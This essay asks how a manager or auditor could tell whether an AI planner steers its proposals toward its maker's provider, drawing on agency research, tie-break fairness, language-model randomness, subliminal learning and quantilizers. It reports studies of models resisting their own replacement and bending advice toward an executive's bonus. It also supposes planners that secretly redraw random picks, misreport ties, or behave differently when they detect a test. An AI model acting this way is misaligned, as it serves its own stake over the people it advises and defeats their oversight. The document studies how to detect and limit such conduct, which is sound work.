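*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as anything that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The rock stops water as well as a purpose-built plug would, so its performance alone would not show that it isn't an agent.

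The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. It gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it chooses right and 30 per cent if it chooses left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left, while one that goes right out of habit will keep choosing right.

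The mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account when it settles on its policy from changes that come too late. They say that a trained policy is generally not an agent by their definition, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They count the training process as an agent, since it would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects during training. Likewise, a thermostat carries on as before if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known that would happen.

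A planner built on a language model is a less clear case, because it can read about the sale in its brief and respond without further training. If its proposals change, its choices followed the company's interest at the time it made them. If they don't, the company may still have trained it to favour A. To test that, someone would have to retrain the planner as the company would have without owning A, then compare the two versions. The manager can't do this without the company's help, but an auditor with access to the training process might be able to.

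### How well an aim predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* returns to inference from behaviour, with a more general model than taking the best of N. For each level of success a system could have at a supposed goal, the method finds the most random behaviour that achieves that level. When there is only one decision, this behaviour has the form

probability of an option ∝ e^(β × utility of that option)

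where a higher β means a more reliable pursuit of the goal. The method then picks the β that best predicts what the system does. Its score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is the gain in average log-probability over a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

The paper describes a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50 and a coin toss has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, or exactly 1 bit. Measuring utility on a different scale doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for a goal the system can't affect.

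The score is zero for uniform choice, but it still depends on what counts as an option. A planner that proposes A 80 per cent of the time scores 0.10 bits for the goal of using A if the options are the eight designs, but 0.66 bits if they are the three providers. After the sale, when A's share of proposals is 50 per cent, the scores are 0.05 and 0.08 bits respectively. The 0.05 is above zero because the planner proposes A less often than uniform choice among the designs would, which is 62.5 per cent of the time. The method gives a positive score for avoiding a goal as well as for pursuing it, although the paper mentions adding a minus sign when a system avoids the goal.

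The method can also search for an unknown goal by trying many utility functions and keeping the one that predicts best. Suppose the planner always proposes the same A design. It scores 0.68 bits for the goal of using A, but 3 bits for the goal of using that exact design. The search would select the narrower goal even if the planner had only copied a template. In the extreme case, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated grid. When they enlarged the target area, a system that went to the area's nearest edge scored lower for the true goal but still scored high for a narrower one.

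MacDermott and his co-authors note that a false goal may predict behaviour in familiar conditions but fail when conditions change. They don't claim that a high score identifies a true goal, but they suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish true goals from false ones.

### Choosing the right stake to change

Selling A tests for only one possible aim, bringing revenue to the planner's maker. A planner that wanted revenue for A itself would make the same proposals whoever owned A. The manager has to work out, for each end she suspects, what would break the link between that end and the choice.

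| Supposed end | Change to the brief | What a planner with that end would do |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for its maker | The maker has sold A to a stranger | Propose A less often |
| Revenue for A, whoever owns it | A will give the hospital's payments to charity | Propose A less often |
| Use of A's software | The builders will put A designs on B, and B designs on A | Propose B more often |

A planner that proposes A only out of habit would keep proposing it in all three cases. The last change works only if the hospital has no reason to prefer either provider, because otherwise a conscientious planner would also switch. None of the three changes would reveal an end the manager hadn't thought of, such as a preference for a programming language that A supports best.

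The same fact that gives a planner a stake in a plan can also affect the plan's merits. If the company that makes the planner also owns A, A's software may work better with the planner's tools. Selling A could end that advantage, which would give any honest adviser a reason to recommend A less often. The manager could estimate this effect by telling a group of independent consultants about the sale. If their rate of recommending A falls from 90 to 75 per cent, the merits might explain about 15 of the planner's 30 points. This estimate is only approximate because it assumes that the planner would respond to the merits as the consultants do.

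The manager could also compare planners from different makers, as *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) does with coding models. Only one of the makers would own A, so the planners would differ in their stake. But they would also differ in their training, and either difference could explain why one proposes A more often.

A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The planner may have missed the news of the sale, or not believed it. If it recognised the experiment as a test, it could keep A's share the same in every version of the brief. The manager can partly guard against this by mentioning the owner in the small print of a realistic contract instead of at the top.

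### Experiments on language models

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a changed-stake test. A model has to decide whether an organisation should replace its current AI system with a new one. The model plays the current system in one version of the task and the new one in the other, with identical performance data in both.

There are four possible pairs of answers. The model is consistent if it recommends the upgrade in both roles or rejects it in both. If it rejects the upgrade when it would be replaced but recommends it when it would be the replacement, the experiment counts this as self-preservation. The reverse pair goes against the model's assigned interest both times. According to the paper, this pair is extremely rare and usually reflects a failure to understand the task.

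The paper's main measure is how often the self-preserving pair occurs. A model that ignored its role and answered by tossing a coin would still produce that pair a quarter of the time, so subtracting the rate of the reverse pair would be safer. The result equals the difference between the two roles in how often the model keeps the old system, which is 30 points for provider A. If the reverse pair is as rare as the paper reports, subtracting it would hardly change the figures.

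In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), the stake belongs to someone other than the model. In one trial, a company expects operating income of $9.77 million, and its chief executive's bonus depends on reaching $9.8 million. The model's reasoning mentions the bonus and includes a calculation that ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to reach the target. The model then recommends ending the programme on the grounds that the lead chemist has left, the company lacks the expertise to keep to schedule, and margins are under pressure.

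Those reasons might be sufficient on their own, so this one trial can't show whether the bonus made a difference. The experiment therefore compares cases with different beneficiaries and also tries pointing out the conflict of interest. *Loyalty Capture* says that these comparisons help to separate sensitivity to the incentive from general caution about investment, but don't establish that a model recognised a conflict and then suppressed it. The comparison would be enough for the manager, because steering requires that A's interest moved the choice, but not that the planner knew it was doing anything wrong or tried to hide it.

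Whether a planner discloses a conflict of interest is separate from whether the conflict influences its choice. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks models for forecasts about the company that made them, then has another model classify what they say about the conflict. Some of the categories distinguish answers that admit a bias, only mention the relationship, or deny its influence. A planner could disclose that its maker owns A and still be steering, or it might say nothing because it ignored the ownership when choosing.

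These experiments assign a role or present a conflict in an artificial task, so they are more useful for learning how to run the test than for predicting what a planner with access to a real hospital's records would do.

### Is the planner without a stake another baseline?

The changed-stake test does not need a distribution over the plans, but it still compares the planner's choices with those of a reference agent. That agent is the same planner after the company has sold A, and it plays the same role as the consultants or the rival planners. It proposes A 50 per cent of the time, so one A proposal scores 1 bit by its standard.

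The manager also has to decide what "without a stake" means. It could mean that the company sold A to a stranger, sold it to a competitor or never bought it. If a competitor owned A, a planner that served the company would have a reason to avoid it. A's share might then fall to 20 per cent, making the difference 60 points instead of 30. The larger figure would include both the effect of owning A and the effect of competing against it. A sale to a stranger with no other connection to the company comes closer to removing the stake without creating a new one.

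This baseline is better than the others for showing steering because the accusation itself specifies what to change. The manager says that the planner favoured A because A's success served its ends, so the relevant comparison is with what it would have proposed if A's success had not served them. That comparison doesn't depend on the hospital's preferences or the number of designs. If consultants recommend A 90 per cent of the time, the company could truthfully say that its planner proposes A less often than they do, even though ownership raised A's share by 30 points.

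The planner without a stake is a poor standard for judging the quality of the advice, though. It might propose A half the time because it was trained carelessly or never learned how hard A is to leave.

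## Checking whether a tie-break is arbitrary

The company that built the planner might respond to the manager's suspicions by pointing to the planner's log, which records that the eight designs tied on every requirement and that the planner picked one arbitrarily. But "arbitrary" has several senses, and a pick can be arbitrary in one sense and still serve the planner's ends.

### Picking without a preference

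Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can choose between options that seem exactly alike. In the late eleventh century the theologian al-Ghazali imagined a hungry man who can take only one of two identical dates. He thought it obvious that the man would take one, and concluded that a will can distinguish between things that don't differ. He needed this conclusion because his opponents argued that God could have had no reason to create the world at one moment rather than another. Averroes replied in the twelfth century that the man is really choosing between eating a date and going hungry, not between the two dates. He has a good reason to eat, and either date will do, so his reason doesn't have to favour one of them.

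Leibniz denied that a perfect tie could occur. He held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and that a will acting without any motive is a fiction. In the traditional example, a donkey starves midway between two equal piles of hay. Leibniz answered that a true tie would require the two halves of the universe to match exactly, including the two halves of the donkey. He thought they never do, so something always inclines the chooser toward one option, even if the chooser doesn't notice it.

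Nicholas Rescher, in "Choice without Preference" (1960), separated reasons for preferring an option from reasons for using a procedure. The hungry man has no reason to prefer either date, but he has a good reason to select one at random, since otherwise he gets neither. In a 1977 essay, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser said that people choose when they decide for reasons and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options, such as identical soup cans. They also thought that people can sensibly pick when reasons do exist. For example, a traveller might pick a hotel because comparing them all would take too long.

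The manager doesn't need to settle this dispute. If Leibniz is right, the planner's pick had a cause, such as the order in which it generated the designs, and she only needs to know whether that cause had anything to do with A's revenue. If Averroes is right, the planner had a reason to propose some design that passes, but that reason doesn't explain why it proposed one that runs on A.

### What "arbitrary" has to mean

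Calling a choice arbitrary may mean that the chooser had no reason for it. The planner's log only partly supports this, because a tie on the requirements shows that they gave no reason to prefer A, but the planner might have had another reason. It might also lean towards A because of its training and be unable to report that it does.

Calling a tie-break arbitrary may also mean that the choice makes no difference to anyone. This is true of picking between identical soup cans, but not of every pick. A person who faces two identical doors, and doesn't know which has something far better behind it, can only pick, but the result could change her life. Similarly, the eight hospital designs tie on the requirements but differ in which company holds the patients' records.

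A choice can also be arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't depend on the chooser's ends. Only this sense bears on steering, which by definition depends on the planner's ends. To show that the pick was arbitrary in this sense, the company would have to show that, for every design,

probability of picking it if A's success serves the planner's ends = probability of picking it if A's success doesn't

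The equation requires the planner's pick to be independent of its ends, but the eight designs can have unequal probabilities. A planner that always picks the provider whose name comes first in the alphabet will pick A every time, and its pick is still independent of its ends as long as nobody adopted the rule to help A.

Equal frequencies don't show independence either. Suppose the planner serves 100 hospitals, and A and B designs tie at all of them. The planner proposes A to the 50 large hospitals, where each contract is worth £2 million, and B to the 50 small ones, where each is worth £200,000. The proposals split evenly, but A gets £100 million of the £110 million, when a fair coin would give it £55 million on average.

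Independence also lets the board prevent steering at this step without deciding whether the baseline should count designs or providers. Drawing one of the eight designs gives A a different chance than drawing one of the three providers, but the planner's ends don't influence either draw.

The planner must not choose the tie-break rule. If it can choose one after seeing the designs, it can try alphabetical order, then the lowest price, then the shortest document, and log whichever rule selects design A. Each rule is acceptable on its own, and the planner would have applied the logged one correctly.

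### Kidney exchanges with the same number of transplants

In kidney exchange, a tie-break can determine who gets a transplant. More than 90,000 people were on the American waiting list in 2025, and most wait three to five years for a kidney from a deceased donor. Some patients have a willing but incompatible donor. An exchange programme looks for swaps, in which each patient receives a kidney from another patient's donor. Surgeons have to perform all the operations in a swap at once so that no donor can back out, which is why most programmes allow only two or three patients per swap.

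The programme's software searches for a plan with as many transplants as possible and returns one such plan. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, write that this leaves the selection of patients to the "whims of solvers", the general-purpose programs that do the search.

When only two-way swaps are possible, ties are normal. Suppose that a plan with the most possible transplants pairs Ann with Bill and leaves out Carl, who could also swap with Bill. Pairing Bill with Carl instead gives the same number of transplants. Whenever a best plan leaves out a patient who could swap with somebody, another equally good plan includes that patient. The possible partner must already be in the plan, because otherwise the programme could add the swap and get two more transplants, so the patient can take the place of the partner's current match. A solver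 that always returns the plan with Ann gives her a 100 per cent chance and Carl none, while a coin toss between the two plans would give each of them 50 per cent.

Three-way swaps can turn the tie into a trade-off between including a particular patient and doing the most transplants. If Bill can either swap with Ann, for two transplants, or join a three-way swap with Carl and Dee, for three, the best plan always leaves Ann out. Chang and colleagues prove that, with two- and three-way swaps, a programme can include any patient who has a possible swap by giving up at most three transplants.

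*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an odd solver tie-break. A school has three places left and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will attend only if both are admitted. Four plans fill all three places: the twins with any one of the other three applicants, or the other three without the twins. In the paper's tests, two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, always left out the twins under default settings, whatever order the applicants were listed in.

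| How the school selects one of the four plans | Each twin's chance | Each other applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi or CPLEX, default settings | 0% | 100% |
| Applicants in random order (twins together), each keeping only the plans that include them if any remain | 50% | 67% |
| Equal chance for each plan | 75% | 50% |
| 40% for the plan without the twins, 20% for each of the rest | 60% | 60% |

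None of these methods steers, since a solver has no stake in who gets a place. The default settings are still the least fair to the twins. Giving the plans equal chances doesn't give the applicants equal chances, so a school that wants to be fair has to decide what to equalise.

Kidney researchers have proposed lotteries for the same reason. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) suggests drawing from a pool of solutions, so that patients whom a fixed plan would exclude get some chance of a transplant. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver had already designed a lottery for two-way swaps that makes patients' chances as equal as possible without reducing the number of transplants. In simulations of a programme running over time, Chang and colleagues found that fair lotteries can shorten waiting times, and that shuffling the patients before each search did about as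 well. But shuffling doesn't always help, as the twins show. It gives patients in equivalent positions the same chance, but a patient whose position the solver always passes over still has none.

A person could steer the choice through a solver even though the solver has no goals. Programmers often add rules that discard some of the tied plans to speed up the search. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that such rules can change which lotteries are possible. Someone who knew which patients a rule would exclude could add it for that reason and say it was there to save computing time.

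### One school lottery or many

School districts often have more applicants than places, and many applicants are in the same priority group. When New York City redesigned its high-school admissions in 2003, officials had to decide whether to give each pupil a single lottery number for all schools or a separate number at each school. Under either method, pupils with the same preferences and priorities have equal chances, but the two methods lead to different assignments.

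Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each and no priorities. Dina and Eli both like X best, then Y, then Z. Farah likes Y best, then X, then Z. Each pupil first applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the best number and rejects the others. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, where they may displace somebody, and this repeats until everyone has a place.

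| Average number of pupils who get | One lottery for all schools | A separate lottery at each school |
|---|---|---|
| Their first choice | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Their second choice | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Their last choice | 1 | 1 |

With separate lotteries, there is a 1 in 6 chance that Farah ends up at X while Dina or Eli ends up at Y, in which case Farah and the pupil at Y would both rather swap. This can't happen with a single lottery, because whichever of the two had the better number would have kept her or his first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, favour a single lottery for New York, based on theory and simulations with the city's data. But the disadvantage of separate lotteries depends on the rest of the procedure. Pathak and Sethuraman (2011), in *Lotteries in Student Assignment*, prove that single and separate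 lotteries are equivalent in a related mechanism that lets pupils trade the priorities their numbers give them.

An official who picked between the two methods to help a particular school would be steering, but neither lottery depends on anyone's ends once the rule is in place. This independence helps researchers. Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Ties*, use New York's admissions to estimate how attending a particular school affects pupils. Some of the city's schools rank applicants by test scores and other criteria, while its unscreened schools use lottery numbers. A pupil's lottery number has nothing to do with ability, so researchers can fairly compare pupils who won and lost the lottery for the same places. If the hospital group drew lots between tied A and B designs, it could compare its hospitals in the same way a few years later, without worrying that the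 planner had sent the easier cases to A.

### How language models pick at random

A planner built on a language model may break a tie the way it answers a request for a random number. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 answers from one model to each of several such requests. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78 per cent of its answers. It gave 7 in 97 per cent of its answers for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 per cent of coin tosses. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of its answers.

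Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated these probabilities directly for 18 families of open models instead of estimating them from samples. Ansari measured unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make every answer equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, it ranges from 0 for an even distribution to a maximum of 0.967. Ansari could compare 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and all 15 became less even. Gemma-3-4b's distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model chose 17 with probability 0.9996. OLMo-2-7B's distance before tuning was only 0.063.

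Some of the models' habits resemble people's. Ansari cites pooled surveys in which 1,770 people were asked for a digit and 28 per cent said 7. The tuned models almost never picked the first or last number in the range, and when choosing from 1 to 100 they gave almost no probability to multiples of 10. But tuning didn't give all the models the same favourite. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before tuning and 15 afterwards.

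Using a larger model doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) collected 75,600 answers from six models and found the large ones at least as biased as the small ones. The language of the request also matters. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 picked integers from −10 to 10 almost evenly when the request was in English, but its answers collapsed when the request was in Chinese.

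These results show that the picks are uneven, not that they serve the models' goals. An uneven pick can still produce a fair draw. Suppose the board shuffles the eight designs, numbers them from 1 to 8 and asks the planner for a number without showing it the list. Every design then has the same chance, even if the planner always answers 7. But if the planner numbers the designs itself and always answers 7, it can control the result by deciding which design is number 7.

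A pick between named options is harder to trust. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined models that had to choose between two people, such as a man and a woman, and then claimed the choice was random. The experiment swapped the two options and counted how often a model chose the same person. A random chooser would do so about half the time, and a model that always took the first option never would. Most models chose the same person more than half the time, so their choices depended on who the options were. Many still showed a strong preference when told to answer at random. The manager should therefore give little weight to the word "arbitrarily" in the planner's log. Swapping the designs can show her whether the pick depends on the provider, but she would also need to vary who owns A to find out whether it depends on A's revenue.

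Repeated picks can also look evenly spread without being independent. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) asked models for sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10. All the models came closer to an even spread than when they gave single numbers, but the tuned ones avoided repeats. More than 99.8 per cent of truly random sequences of that length contain at least one repeat. Similarly, a planner that makes ten proposals in one conversation might alternate between A and B, so that the totals look fair even though each pick depends on the one before.

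Sometimes a rounding difference in the hardware breaks the tie. This can happen when operators set a language model to always give its most probable answer and two answers have nearly equal probabilities. Ansari ran identical models on two computers that stored numbers in different formats. With this setting, the two computers gave different answers in 8 of 125 comparisons. Rounding is unrelated to A's revenue, but the planner's ends could still have made an A design tie with a better one.

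### Preferences hidden in numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model's preferences can affect choices that look meaningless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass a preference to another model through number sequences. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment.

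They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list, kept 10,000 answers, and used them to train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no instruction. Then they asked both students about their favourites, without mentioning the teacher's.

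In the largest reported effect, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78 per cent. Both students were versions of Qwen2.5-7B. But some other Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any preference.

Looking at the numbers would not have revealed the preference, because teachers with and without one favoured the same numbers, such as 123 and 678. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups' numbers apart, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. But in other models, number frequencies carry much of the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated artificial sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies.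 These sequences kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in small Pythia models, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect vanished when the teacher and student started from different random weights. Their explanation was that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves it towards the other's traits. Tang and colleagues tested many pairs of small Pythia models and found that different starting weights made the effect much weaker but did not always eliminate it.

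| What the teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect is also fragile within a single model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the original weights without changing them. One student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the prompt began with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect faded when the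 addition was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute this last result because they found an effect in a small Pythia model after training all its weights.

The experiments give the manager reason to be wary of statistical checks, because a planner's tie-breaks could depend on its preferences even if they pass an ordinary test for patterns. They don't show that a model picks numbers in order to spread its preferences, since a preference can affect a model's output without directing it toward a goal. The researchers changed what the teacher liked, and its numbers changed. To test for steering, they would have had to change which numbers would serve that preference, just as the manager changes who owns A.

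### Taking the draw away from the planner

The simplest remedy is for the board to choose the design itself. It fixes the list of tied designs, numbers them, and draws a number from a source the planner can't influence, such as a die or a public lottery. An ordinary random number generator would also work. Ansari ran one through the test that the language models had failed, and its distance from an even distribution was 0.004 over 200,000 draws.

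If the planner runs the generator, the board needs a record of every draw. A planner that can secretly draw again whenever it gets B or C will get an A design within three draws 95 per cent of the time. Each draw would be random, so a log showing only the final one would not reveal the redraws.

The board should also decide which designs are tied. A planner steering toward A could report a tie when an A design is slightly worse than a B design, and a clear winner when the A design is slightly better. It would then get A every time A was better and 62.5 per cent of the time when A was worse, even with a fair draw from all eight designs.

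## Judging how much harm the choice can do

A fair draw keeps the planner's goals out of the choice among approved designs, but it takes effort to organise, and the board may wonder whether it is worth it. If all eight designs would serve the hospital about equally well, a planner that steers towards A does little damage. But if one of them has a hidden flaw that would expose every patient's records, letting the planner choose could be disastrous. The danger depends on how common plans with serious hidden flaws are among those that pass, how many plans the planner can look through, and how much harm a bad one would do.

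### How common harmful plans are

Suppose that, under some baseline, a share b of the passing set is harmful. These plans pass because the reviewer can't see what is wrong with them. The planner looks at N plans, each drawn independently from the baseline, and proposes a harmful one if it finds any. Each draw is harmless with probability 1 − b, so all N are harmless with probability (1 − b)^N, and

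probability of harm = 1 − (1 − b)^N

| Harmful share of the baseline (b) | Plans the planner sees (N) | Harm from a blind choice | Harm from a planner that seeks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 3 in 10 | 2 | 30% | 51% |

The first two planners have the same goal and search the same amount, but one almost never manages to do harm, while the other almost always does. The third planner can choose between only two plans, and it does harm about half the time.

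The probability of harm is never more than N × b, and it is close to N × b when that product is small. If the baseline is one in a million, a planner would have to look at about 693,000 plans to have an even chance of finding a harmful one. That is a large number to search if the plans are hospital designs, but it may not be if they are short computer programs.

It might seem that a planner becomes more dangerous the further it moves from the baseline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains why distance is a poor guide. The paper concerns AI systems that exploit mistakes in the scores used to improve them, and one way of exploiting such a mistake is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Taking the best of N draws moves the distribution of choices by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most

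ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 8.5 bits for 1,000 draws and 0.28 bits for two. The planner in the first row of the table may therefore move much further than the one in the last row, but the one in the last row is about 500 times as likely to do harm. As Wahi puts the general point, a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already close to the baseline, while a large change can lead somewhere harmless.

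The manager should check two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that the draws are independent. Suppose the planner builds every draft on the same faulty encryption library for 1 request in 100, and all its other drafts are harmless. Then b is 0.01, and the probability of harm stays at 0.01 whether the planner looks at one draft or a thousand. The second assumption is that the planner searches by drawing at random. A planner that can choose a flaw and then work out a design that contains it may do as well as a random search with a very large N.

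She also has to estimate b, and small values of b are hard to confirm. If independent security experts examine 200 designs drawn from the baseline and find nothing harmful, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that b is below about 1.5 per cent. If b were 1.5 per cent, a planner that looked at 46 designs would have an even chance of finding a harmful one. To show in the same way that b is below one in a million, the experts would have to examine about three million designs.

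### Limiting how far the planner can depart

The quantilizers mentioned earlier limit this danger by design. Jessica Taylor proposed them, and MIRI, the research institute where she worked, summarised the rule they follow in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks actions by how well they are expected to achieve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q of a baseline distribution, such as one of human choices. If q is 1, it copies the baseline. If q is 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent, and as q approaches zero it acts more like a system that always takes the best action it can find.

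The guarantee follows in two steps. Suppose the baseline gives a plan probability p. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up what remains by 1/q, so

quantilizer's probability of a plan ≤ p/q

Now attach to each plan a cost, which may be zero but not negative. The expected cost is the sum, over all plans, of probability times cost. No probability has grown by a factor of more than 1/q, so the sum can't have either:

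quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (1/q) × baseline's expected cost

Picking from the top 10 per cent of plans does at most 10 times as much harm on average as picking from the baseline, and picking from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harms are or which plans cause them.

The derivation also doesn't depend on the ranking, so the same limit would apply to a quantilizer that ranked the designs by A's revenue or by how much damage they would do. This makes the guarantee unusually useful to a manager who doubts the planner's goals, provided that the planner samples as described and can't change the baseline.

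A similar limit applies to a planner that takes the best of N draws. It can propose only plans it has drawn, and the chance that it draws a given plan at least once is at most N × p. The expected harm is therefore at most N times the baseline's. The N × b limit on the probability of harm is the special case in which every harmful plan does 1 unit of harm and every other plan does none.

Taylor's method serves its goal as well as any given limit on expected harm allows. If a system gave some plan a probability above p/q, all the harm might come from that plan, and the expected harm would exceed the limit. So to guarantee the limit whatever harm each plan would do, a system has to keep every plan's probability at or below p/q. Within those caps, it does best at its goal by giving the highest-ranked plans their maximum probability first, which is what a quantilizer does.

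MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making people die of something else first. If this strategy is very improbable under the baseline, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if it scores highest on a badly written goal. The baseline also makes the quantilizer unlikely to hand the job to another system that maximises without limit, which is one way a system with only modest targets can cause trouble.

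Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the consultants' designs for the hospital has a hidden flaw that would cost £50 million. The baseline's expected cost is then £500. A planner that picks from the top 1 per cent of such designs has an expected cost of at most £50,000, which the hospital might accept in return for a much better system. But if 1 in 100 designs has the flaw, the baseline's expected cost is £500,000 and the limit is £50 million, the full cost of the flaw, so the guarantee doesn't even rule out a planner that always picks a flawed design.

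Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose rival planners propose A 40 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer with q set to 0.4 ranks A designs first. It proposes A every time, which is within its limit of 2.5 times the baseline. If ten hospitals in a region each use it, all ten will run on A. Ten independent draws from the rivals' answers would all be A only about 1 time in 9,500. For losses that each hospital suffers separately, the total is still at most 2.5 times the baseline's. But the harm from an outage that closes every emergency department in the region depends on the combination of designs, and the quantilizer makes ten A designs 2.5¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing all ten designs as a single package would restore the limit of 2.5, but would leave much less freedom to improve each design. MIRI reports that Taylor recognised this weakness in repeated games, and another in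 settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. In those settings the baseline's expected losses are already high, and the quantilizer may multiply them without keeping the gains that used to offset them.

### Finding a baseline worth trusting

A limit of 100 times the baseline's harm is reassuring only if that harm is tiny. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that one should be able to sample from the baseline many times without ever getting a bad output, but that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The natural alternative is to train a model to imitate what people do and use its predictions as the baseline. At the hospital, this would mean training a model on consultants' designs and letting the planner pick from the best of the model's designs.

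However, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitation of trustworthy people isn't itself trustworthy. They study a related safeguard, in which developers train an AI system to earn reward but penalise it for moving away from a baseline policy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The baseline is a model that predicts what trusted people would do.

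In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to give some probability to actions that the people it models would never take. Suppose that consultants would never store patient records without encryption. A limited number of their designs isn't enough evidence to establish this, so a model trained on those designs may give unencrypted storage a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a new kind of system. A planner that copied the model exactly would be at zero distance from it but at infinite distance from the consultants, because it would sometimes do what they never do. A quantilizer that picked from the top 0.1 per cent could leave the records unencrypted every time, if its ranking put such designs first. It would still be within its limit, because the limit is measured against the model's predictions, including the mistaken ones, instead of what the consultants actually do.

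More training data may not help much. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts that the people will pursue the highest possible reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer. Past data can't distinguish the two, because their predictions have been identical so far. If the twin is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The predictor must therefore give non-negligible weight to the possibility that trusted people will start pursuing reward above all else as soon as something new happens, and a system that maximises reward can exploit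 that possibility for a small, fixed penalty.

As the data grow, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, which strengthens the safeguard. But Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They compare it to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep meeting new road conditions however much driving they have recorded.

Because real language models are not idealised predictors, the researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and a system trained for reward while staying close to the model exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that the experiment doesn't test their claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple. The experiment is evidence that the problem can arise outside the theory, but it doesn't show how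 often the problem would matter in practice.

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this with a baseline that asks for help when it is uncertain. This imitator would leave the unfamiliar storage question to the hospital's engineers, whereas an ordinary one would spread its probability over everything it couldn't exclude. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes far too much computation to run, and the researchers say they lack the tools to test the idea. There is also no settled way to build a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant calls how to train one an open problem.

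### Three views of where the danger lies

One could conclude from the formula that the baseline determines how much the manager should worry about the planner's ends. If one plan in a million is harmful, she needn't worry much unless the planner searches on a huge scale. If one in a hundred is harmful, she should assume that any planner with bad ends and a reasonable search budget will find a harmful plan.

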